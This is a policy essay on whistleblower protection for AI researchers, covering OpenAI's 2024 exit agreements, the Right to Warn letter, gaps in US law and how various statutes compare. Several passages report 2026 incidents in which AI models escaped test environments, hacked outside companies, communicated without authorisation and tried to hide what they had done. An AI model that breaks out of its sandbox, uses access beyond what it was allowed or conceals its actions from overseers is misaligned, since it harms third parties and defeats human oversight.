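# Protecting AI researchers who speak publicly about safety: the case from transformative AI, the proposals and the objections

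## What this speech is, and what restrains it today

Public-interest speech about AI safety is speech, by someone with relevant knowledge, about whether AI systems are dangerous and whether the companies that build them handle the danger well. Insiders have most of that knowledge. They are the current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and the outside evaluators to whom those companies give non-public access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed whistleblower protection among the ways to reduce it.

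Contracts, pay arrangements and employment rules deter insiders from speaking publicly. US whistleblower law is meant to protect those who speak, but it covers only part of what they might warn about. The documents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave departing staff in early 2024 combined several of these pressures.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity. Equity vests when an employee has worked long enough to own it, so most people would think of vested equity as pay already earned. But under the exit letter and General Release that OpenAI (2024) drew up for people who resigned, leavers could keep their vested equity, then held as units in a holding company, only if they signed a release of claims. The letter gave them 60 days to sign, but the release itself became void unless they signed within seven days.

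A departing employee who signed the release gave up legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. The employee also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner calculated to harm the company's reputation. This promise was a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even when every fact in it is already public, and it had no end date. The employee also had to keep "proprietary information" secret at all times unless the chief operating officer consented in writing. The definition included trade secrets, staffing, policies, practices and "philosophies". The terms of the release were confidential too, with exceptions for the employee's lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and for disclosures that the law required or protected. If OpenAI established a breach, it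 could take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

The release's one exception let a departing employee give information to any state or federal agency, but only after waiving the right to recover money as a result.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. On the internet forum LessWrong, in a thread where simeon_c had asked whether donors should compensate him, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity would have made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He had passed it up to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. That uncertainty matters for drafting protections because whistleblower statutes generally protect people for making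 a particular report, and Kokotajlo had none to make.

The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that she had seen the agreement. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, she described a lifelong ban on criticism, a ban on acknowledging that the agreement existed, and the loss of all vested equity for anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post: "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that Todor Markov, a former employee who by then worked for a competitor,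 Anthropic, alleged in a court declaration of April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegation.

Vox followed up with leaked company documents, which Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) summarised, and on 23 May OpenAI backed down. In a memo to former staff, described by NBC Los Angeles, it promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. Kokotajlo kept his under that promise. OpenAI also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause bound both sides. That exception probably explains why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to "a majority" of past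 employees rather than all. As reported, the promises did not change confidentiality duties.

It is doubtful that the threat to vested equity would have held up in court, as some participants in the LessWrong thread said at the time. OpenAI says it never carried the threat out. But the threat could still keep people quiet, because a leaver with seven days to decide had to weigh the chance of winning against possibly losing most of their savings and owing the company's legal fees if they lost.

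### Four kinds of speech

Discussion of AI whistleblowers often groups together acts that differ in what they reveal and who hears them. Rules that suit one kind of act can be badly wrong for another, so it helps to distinguish four kinds.

Internal objection is raised only within the company, as in a safety tester's report or a complaint to a manager or the board. Keeping a concern in-house does not make it safe to raise. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company attributed the dismissal to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true.

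Criticism that reveals no secrets goes to the public and consists of opinion, argument or facts already known. Two people who left AI companies made such criticisms without disclosing anything a competitor could use. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risk, left in May 2024, he wrote that the company's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post claiming that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends.

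A confidential report to an authority may contain secrets, but only officials receive them. In July 2024 news broke that one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* covered their letter to the SEC's chair. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and barred them from taking government whistleblower awards. The General Release only partly supports this, because it restricted money recoveries but expressly allowed leavers to give information to agencies. However, the complaint covered more than that document. In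 a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) listed employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements among the whistleblowers' concerns, and worried that they might be stifling protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making.

Public release of confidential information is the most contested of the four, because it cannot be undone. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who told the press how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. His disclosure was followed by federal inquiries, and Katyal counts him among the first and few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The leak of the OpenAI exit papers arguably belongs here too, because any signatory who gave them to a reporter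 would, going by the wording of the legal release, have broken its confidentiality clause.

Whether criticism counts as disclosure depends heavily on how a contract defines a secret. If the definition covers staffing, practices and philosophies, a former employee who says the safety team was too small has arguably disclosed proprietary information. Cautious critics therefore speak in generalities, which exposes them to the complaint that they have no evidence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised this problem in June 2024, after Kokotajlo and others had accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. Kokotajlo had by then turned down the exit agreement, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still bound him.

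### What holds insiders back

Employment in nearly all of the United States is at will by default. Either side may end the job at any time and for any reason, unless a statute, a contract or a court-made exception forbids that reason. An employer who dislikes a researcher's blog post can therefore dismiss its author, and usually owes no explanation. Dismissing someone for speaking is one form of retaliation, and others include demotion, blacklisting and the loss of shares.

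The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, restrains only government, including legislatures, officials and public agencies acting as employers. A researcher whom a private company dismisses for public criticism has no constitutional claim against it, though people often assume otherwise. Protection therefore depends on contracts and on statutes, through which Congress or a state can create a right against private employers.

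Contracts add duties that continue after the job ends. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, and almost every technology company uses one, for ordinary reasons. People who have signed such agreements disagree about how much they silence people. One participant in the LessWrong thread had signed OpenAI non-disclosure agreements at least three times, once just to give a talk at its office. He thought them unobjectionable because they leave a person free to discuss whatever they learned elsewhere, and considered non-disparagement agreements far worse. Another replied that in practice people dislike navigating the legal ambiguity and default to sharing almost nothing about the organisation. Both can be right, since the first was describing what a narrow agreement permits and the second how people behave when they cannot tell whether theirs is narrow. A clause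 that makes the agreement itself secret makes this worse, because colleagues and journalists then cannot tell whether someone is silent because they are content.

Pay in shares restrains insiders even when no clause mentions speech. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reported the average at that company. Employees lose unvested shares when their job ends, so dismissal can cost a researcher far more than a salary. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and by his account employees there must stay six before their stock vests. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". OpenAI cut this initial wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and by December had told staff it would end it altogether, according to *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (Bloomberg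 Law, 2025). That helps new recruits, but where shares continue to vest in instalments, as is common, a longer-serving employee always has the next instalment to lose.

Vested shares also discourage speaking out, but for a different reason. Owners of stock in a private company often cannot sell it at will, so they stay exposed to the company's fortunes long after leaving. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just founded his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. Markov told Goldman that most of the risk in joining the case against OpenAI was that the case's success would damage the value of his shares, which held a large fraction of his life's savings. This deterrent works without any threat from an employer, and a ban on retaliation would not remove it.

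Trade-secret law applies whether or not anyone has signed a contract. It protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue for damages and ask a court to stop further disclosure, and deliberate theft can be a federal crime. A test result showing that an AI system has a dangerous capability may be both a commercial secret and evidence of a public hazard. Katyal argues more generally that intellectual property has come to obstruct scrutiny of automated systems, and she looks to whistleblower protection as a counterweight. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover a researcher who wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

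Speaking publicly is riskier for foreign researchers whose visas depend on their employer. The H-1B, for example, which US companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad, requires a sponsoring employer. A holder who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, possibly with their family.

### The gap in US whistleblower law

The United States has no general whistleblower statute. Congress has legislated sector by sector, usually after a scandal. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection, describe the gaps this leaves for AI workers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even where nobody has broken a law,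 but only government employees can use it. Statutes for private-sector workers cover named kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws require the worker to report a violation of law, and the exception they name is New York. This patchwork helps explain why the OpenAI whistleblowers of 2024 took their complaint about gagging clauses to the SEC, a financial regulator that had rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it.

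Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an event from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had seen the weakness in the test environment beforehand and warned a government body. The Whistleblower Protection Act would not apply, because the employee works for a private company. The financial statutes would be of little use, because nobody has deceived investors. Running a risky evaluation may break no law, in which case most state statutes would not apply either. If OpenAI then dismissed the employee for the warning, it would be unclear whether any general law forbade it. Statutes written for AI, including California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, have begun to cover part of this gap.

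Some lawyers think the gap is smaller. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter of June 2024 that whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, and Stephen Kohn, a veteran whistleblower attorney, disagreed. Whistleblower Network News reports his view that about 45 states, including California, recognise a public-policy exception to employment at will, and that it should cover an AI worker with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact". The exception does give dismissed researchers some recourse. But judges developed it case by case, and courts in many states, including California, want the policy to rest on an existing constitutional provision, statute or regulation, which a new kind of danger tends to lack. Workers must also lose their jobs and sue before they learn whether the exception applies. They can sign the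 claim away, too. The claims that OpenAI's departing staff released in 2024 to keep their shares included "violation of public policy".

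## Why the stakes of advanced AI are said to justify special protection

The gaps in US whistleblower law would be a reason to protect AI workers even if AI were no more dangerous than an ordinary industry. Many advocates go further and argue that advanced AI could do so much harm, so fast, that it would be too dangerous for the people who build it to stay silent. The best-known statement of this view is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that current and former employees of AI companies published on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the OpenAI exit agreements became public.

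### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. The former employees included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there at the time and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent scientists in the field, endorsed the letter.

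The signatories affirmed AI's "unprecedented benefits" and then listed its dangers, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems that might end in human extinction. They noted that AI companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged these risks. But the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories doubted that special corporate structures (OpenAI's non-profit board would be an example) could change that. The companies also know what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are, but in the signatories' view they had only weak duties to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society.

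They concluded that, so long as no government effectively oversees the companies, present and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements let those employees raise concerns only with the company, which may itself be the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers illegal acts, and no law yet dealt with many of the risks that worried them. The argument weakens as government oversight improves.

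They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff and former staff may raise concerns with those same bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
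4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, explained that each principle covers a different kind of information. The ban on non-disparagement agreements covers public facts and personal opinions. Reports made through the anonymous process can include any confidential information relevant to a risk, because the recipients must keep it confidential. Open criticism can include confidential information that would not help a competitor copy the technology, such as internal discussions showing that a company does not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Public release can include any information, including trade secrets, but only as a last resort.

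Employees are free to go public directly until an adequate anonymous process exists, after which they must try that process first. Saunders imagines an employee who reports a concern, hears nothing within the 30 days her company promised for a response, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as she can. He contrasts her with someone who ignores a working process and posts trade secrets in a rant on Twitter.

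The principle on public release drew objections even from people who sympathised with the other three. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, thought those three should be "entirely uncontroversial" but that this one was "asking a lot". He reproduced a reply from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who believed the principle would let safety staff disclose secrets at their own discretion. He also quoted OpenAI's official response, in which a spokeswoman agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" but did not accept any of the four principles.

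The principles were requests to companies, and Saunders was careful to call them principles, not laws. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) point out in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that nobody can enforce such voluntary commitments without a legal requirement behind them. The letter nevertheless helped start the legislative effort. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) trace the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill introduced in May 2025, to the controversy over the exit agreements, which had also prompted the letter.

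### The argument as premises

Advocates have since widened the letter's reasoning. Put as premises, the argument for special protection runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause vast harm that nobody can undo.
2. The evidence of danger sits inside a few companies.
3. Those companies profit from silence and have few duties to disclose.
4. Law lags behind the technology, so a dangerous act may be legal.
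5. Events move faster than legislatures, so nobody can count on fixing the law once a danger appears.

In any hazardous industry, companies hold the evidence of danger and profit from keeping quiet about it. A nuclear operator knows the condition of its pipes and an airline knows which inspections it skipped, and neither gains by disclosing problems. Congress has accepted this reasoning many times. It passed the Whistleblower Protection Act in 1989 and has since, by Katyal's count, put whistleblower protections into more than fifty other federal statutes, some of which apply to private employers. Nuclear workers, airline staff and employees of listed companies all have such protections. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* also lists railway and food workers. This reasoning makes a good case for giving AI workers the protection that others already have,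 but it does not show that they need more.

Both premises have also weakened somewhat since 2024. California's SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Lau and Frame (2026), in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal testing centre examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. But these agreements are voluntary, as was OpenAI's decision to let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

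Hugging Face disclosed that break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. Companies do sometimes disclose such incidents, and when the harm reaches outsiders, the victims can report it. But before July only someone inside OpenAI could have noticed the weakness in the test environment. Insiders are hardest to replace as a source before a hazard has hurt anyone, which is also when a warning is most useful.

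Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999, to show how law can lag behind technology. By the time courts settled whether Napster was legal, new sites with slightly different technology had appeared. Bullock and Arnold imagine an AI company whose safety tests show that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this would be illegal, so an employee who reported it could fall into the same legal gap as one who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in.

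A statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking will cover most of what matters in aviation, because an airline that skips an inspection has usually broken a rule. Frontier AI has few such rules, so the same statute would cover less. This difference is due more to the industry's youth than to anything peculiar to AI. It should shrink as legislatures write rules, and it has already begun to. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the imaginary company's lie about its tests might now be an offence that an employee could safely report under California's general whistleblower statute. This is uncertain because SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Bullock and Arnold put the damage at tens of millions of dollars plus crippled infrastructure, so the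 employee would have to argue that the harm from the crippled infrastructure brought the total above the threshold.

The federal whistleblower bill is decent evidence that events in AI can move faster than legislation. It had sponsors from both parties and, as far as Bullock and Arnold could tell in mid-2025, no substantial opposition from industry. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the bill was still pending, after Senator Chuck Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. In the meantime, AI models had broken into several companies.

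Congress has been slow to respond to crises in other industries too. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, almost two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. But finance and aviation have regulators with standing emergency powers. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, and needed no new law to do it. The United States has no dedicated AI regulator with such powers, although the executive branch has shown that it can improvise. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the executive branch imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then rescinded the controls by the end of the month. Warnings from researchers are therefore useful even if Congress cannot act within a year, because other officials can act within weeks.

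The podcast host Rob Wiblin draws a different conclusion from the speed of events. He argues that if there is no time to wait for governments, staff must object loudly, and sometimes quit and speak out, because companies fear losing the people they need. His argument supports public criticism as well as confidential reports.

The premise that advanced AI could cause vast and irreversible harm is the most particular to AI and the least settled. A reactor accident can ruin a region and a banking crisis can cost trillions of dollars, but people recover from both. Advocates of special protection often have in mind transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would match or exceed those of the industrial revolution, and some think it could end in extinction. Wiblin notes that even the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

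The incidents of 2026 support only part of the premise. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. The damage was limited and the company eventually contained it, so the events are much better evidence that control can fail than that failure would be catastrophic, which is still a forecast.

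### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on that forecast. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a frontier developer creates a serious hazard and fails to address it, and a 50% chance that an insider sees the hazard. The insider speaks up 20% of the time without legal protection and 50% of the time with it. Speaking up averts the harm one time in ten. If the harm happens, it costs $100 billion.

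Protection raises the chance of speaking by 30 percentage points, so the extra chance of averting the harm in any year is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.00015,

or about one in 6,700. Multiplied by $100 billion, that is an expected gain of $15 million a year. Protection also encourages people who turn out to be wrong. If it produces 20 extra false alarms a year, and each costs $0.5 million in investigation and delay, the bill comes to $10 million.

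| Chance that speaking averts the harm | Size of the harm | Expected gain per year | Cost of false alarms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $15 million | $10 million | +$5 million |
| 5% | $100 billion | $7.5 million | $10 million | −$2.5 million |
| 10% | $10 trillion | $1.5 billion | $10 million | +$1.49 billion |
| 5% | $10 trillion | $750 million | $10 million | +$740 million |

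For a harm of $100 billion, protection is worth its cost if speaking averts the harm 10% of the time but not if it does so 5% of the time, and nobody can tell those two rates apart in advance. For a harm of $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of annual world output, the other numbers hardly matter. Protection would still be worth its cost if speaking averted the harm only 0.1% of the time, or if there were 2,000 extra false alarms a year instead of 20.

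The chance that a warning averts harm depends largely on who receives it. In the Lawfare podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein doubted that telling the government about a dangerous model would achieve much, because the government might do nothing. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, largely agreed about the present but defended the bill as a foundation for later government capacity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on California's plans, suggested that handling reports properly may matter even more than protecting the people who make them from retaliation.

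In the illustration, protecting insiders and having a more effective recipient for their warnings reinforce each other. With a harm of $100 billion and no protection, the warnings are worth $10 million a year. Protection alone adds $15 million, and a recipient twice as effective adds $10 million. Doing both adds $40 million, because more people speak and each warning counts for more. A drafter who protects reports but names no office able to evaluate them gives up much of the benefit.

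The calculation also assumes that companies do not react. Rozenshtein suggested that they might hire fewer people, screen recruits for loyalty or split up information so that fewer employees see anything worth reporting. If splitting up information cut the chance that an insider sees the hazard from 50% to 20%, it would cancel the whole gain, since half of 20% and a fifth of 50% are both 10%. Bullock thought the worry valid in theory but saw little sign in 2025 that companies feared whistleblowers enough to reorganise. He may be right, though the July 2026 incidents and the argument that followed have probably given companies more reason to do so.

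### Objections to the rationale

**Very large stakes can justify almost any rule.** The last two rows of the table should worry a drafter, because if the harm is big enough, the same calculation would justify protecting an employee who posts a company's entire model online, or banning the research altogether.

One answer is that large stakes can also be a reason not to protect some disclosures. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an overbroad law could endanger the public if it protected people who published details that helped criminals or foreign powers reproduce a dangerous capability. In the illustration, protection lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points. If careless disclosures raised the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by the same amount, the benefit would disappear, whether the harm was $100 billion or $10 trillion. Drafters therefore cannot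 decide which disclosures to protect from the size of the harm alone. They have to compare probabilities, and on that comparison confidential reports to competent officials do much better than publication.

Another answer, from Zvi, is that some rules should stand even though a person ought to break them in a true emergency and accept the consequences. He calls this "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn". It keeps extreme cases from dictating the general rule, but it relies on people being willing to ruin themselves. Rozenshtein thought that people who expect the end of the world might well speak anyway, in which case protection would change little. Bullock replied that immediate concerns about comfort influence people's decisions to a surprising degree. If Rozenshtein is right and such people already speak 45% of the time, protection adds only five percentage points, and the gain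 at $100 billion falls from $15 million to $2.5 million, well below the cost of the false alarms.

Others base the case on how little protection would burden companies and innovation, rather than on the enormous harms AI could cause. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, assume only a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years. They warn that governments which wait until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately, and want them to build information channels early while avoiding overregulation. Bullock (2026) ranks whistleblower protection among the top-priority light-touch measures because it adds security without significantly hindering innovation. This form of the argument is the most robust because it doesn't depend on a particular forecast. But it supports only protections that place little burden on honest companies, such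 as a ban on punishing confidential reports. It does not clearly support a right to publish trade secrets, which could harm those companies a great deal.

**Experts disagree about the risk.** Some think catastrophe is likely and others think the idea is absurd, so it may seem odd to base employment law on one side's fears. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that this disagreement may also make it hard for a worker to prove a "substantial and specific danger", the threshold in federal whistleblower law. The remedy it describes is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

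Experts mostly disagree about forecasts, but much of what insiders can report is fact. Whether a test environment had a hole in it, or a company misdescribed its test results, does not depend on anyone's view of extinction. Some of the disagreement also persists because the evidence is private, and more disclosure would narrow it. Expert disagreement is a stronger objection to protecting warnings that consist of little more than a forecast. Rozenshtein asked about an employee who sees a model improve its own code so well that superintelligence seems close. Bullock thought it debatable whether the federal bill would cover that case, but he said the bill's threshold exists to filter out claims like a Google employee's that a chatbot was sentient.

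**Those who speak may not be typical.** Zvi himself remarked that a small percentage of OpenAI's current and former staff signed the letter. People who give up money to speak are likely to be unusually worried, principled, or angry with their employer. Legislators who hear only from them could get a skewed picture of what insiders believe.

Whether the researchers who speak out are representative hardly matters for a report of fact, because an investigator can check it. It matters more when a legislature treats a few resignations as a sample of expert opinion. But the employees who stay silent are not a neutral sample either, since many of them own shares in the company. Retaliation probably makes the bias worse by discouraging the moderately worried first, so that those who still speak are the ones with the strongest convictions or the most savings. Nanda is a counterexample. He signed the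 letter while saying that he had nothing to warn about at any current or former employer, and he wanted to make clear that the demand applied to every frontier developer, not just OpenAI. If protection brought more people like him forward, the speakers would become more representative.

Evidence from other industries does not settle the matter. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, but it includes only people who spoke out, so it cannot be used to determine how they differed from colleagues who kept quiet.

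Mandatory disclosure and audits might work better, because audits cover everyone on a schedule and do not depend on an individual's courage. If insiders matter only because oversight is missing, as the letter's wording suggests, the obvious remedy is to supply that oversight.

Bullock and Arnold answered in 2025 that the United States had mostly not made such tools mandatory and was unlikely to do so soon. But California has since legislated, and the draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would require twice-yearly outside audits and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. No federal mandate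 had passed by the start of December, and in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the timing of any law uncertain. Still, these developments weaken any case for whistleblower protection that assumes audits will never be required.

Their other reply, that regulators and auditors still need insiders, is stronger. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises a heavily regulated industry and has still paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion for their information. Auditors also need employees to tell them where to look. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves, either because they fear breaching confidentiality agreements or because all staff would gain from a product launch or a rise in the company's value. It lists whistleblower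 protection among the remedies.

In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the company had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI denies that it dismissed him or his two colleagues for raising safety concerns and says that they broke rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees who read Korbak's may now hesitate to answer auditors candidly. A legislature that requires audits will therefore need to protect the people who talk to the auditors.

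**Justifying protection by the risk of catastrophe can lead to a law that covers few other harms.** For example, Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* objects that SB 53's high threshold leaves out biased hiring systems, the energy costs of data centres and harm to children's mental health, all of which insiders may know about long before the public does. Advocates of the stakes argument can support a broader law, and the two premises that AI shares with other hazardous industries apply equally to these harms. But legislators who accept protection only because AI might kill thousands of people have little reason to extend it to an employee who reports that a chatbot is harming teenagers.

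## Which warnings and which people a law should cover

Legislators who agree that AI workers need protection still have to decide which warnings the law should cover and who may give them. Existing statutes and current proposals differ widely on both, and a few words in a definition can determine whether a researcher keeps their job.

### Five thresholds

The narrowest rule protects only reports of lawbreaking. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, is an example. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. An employee who is reasonably mistaken about the law is still protected, but the statute does not protect someone who reports that a legal activity is dangerous, even if they are right.

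The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), covers warnings about two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is any security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who turn out to be wrong are still protected if their belief was both sincere and reasonable, which is a stricter test than the good faith standard Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

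The bill also covers far more than AI companies. It applies to anyone in commerce who pays for work, and its definition of artificial intelligence includes most machine learning but excludes common products such as word processors and map navigation. A nurse who warns a regulator that a hospital's diagnostic system is missing cancers could claim the bill's protection just as a researcher at OpenAI could.

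SB 53 sets the highest bar, protecting a warning about danger only if the danger meets its definition of catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

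SB 53 separately protects reports that a developer has broken the act. This protection is useful because the largest developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who sees the company ignoring its framework can report that without estimating how many people might die.

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects a worker who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Until 2022, most workers had to show an actual violation that also created such a danger. The statute applies in every industry and sets no minimum number of deaths, but it does not cover dangers only to national security.

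The Right to Warn letter used the loosest term of the five, "risk-related concerns", and did not define it. The signatories listed such a wide range of dangers that almost any serious worry about AI would qualify. A voluntary promise can be that vague, but a statute that lets a court order a company to rehire someone has to give both the company and the employee a fair idea in advance of which concerns it covers.

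### Four warnings compared

Suppose that an employee covered by the law in question reasonably believes each of the warnings below and takes it to a government agency that the law allows.

| Warning | Lawbreaking only | Federal bill | SB 53 | New York statute | "Risk-related concerns" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test may break out of its test environment | Usually no, since few laws govern testing | Probably, if the danger is specific and the company has not dealt with it | Only if the escape could be catastrophic or the company is breaking SB 53 | Probably, if it endangers people's health or safety | Yes |
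| A product endangers minors | Only if the product breaks a particular law | Probably, if the company has not dealt with the danger | Almost never | Probably | Probably |
| A system discriminates | Yes, if the discrimination is illegal | Yes, if it breaks federal law | No | Yes, if the employer's conduct is illegal | Yes |
| Building self-improving AI at this pace is reckless | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

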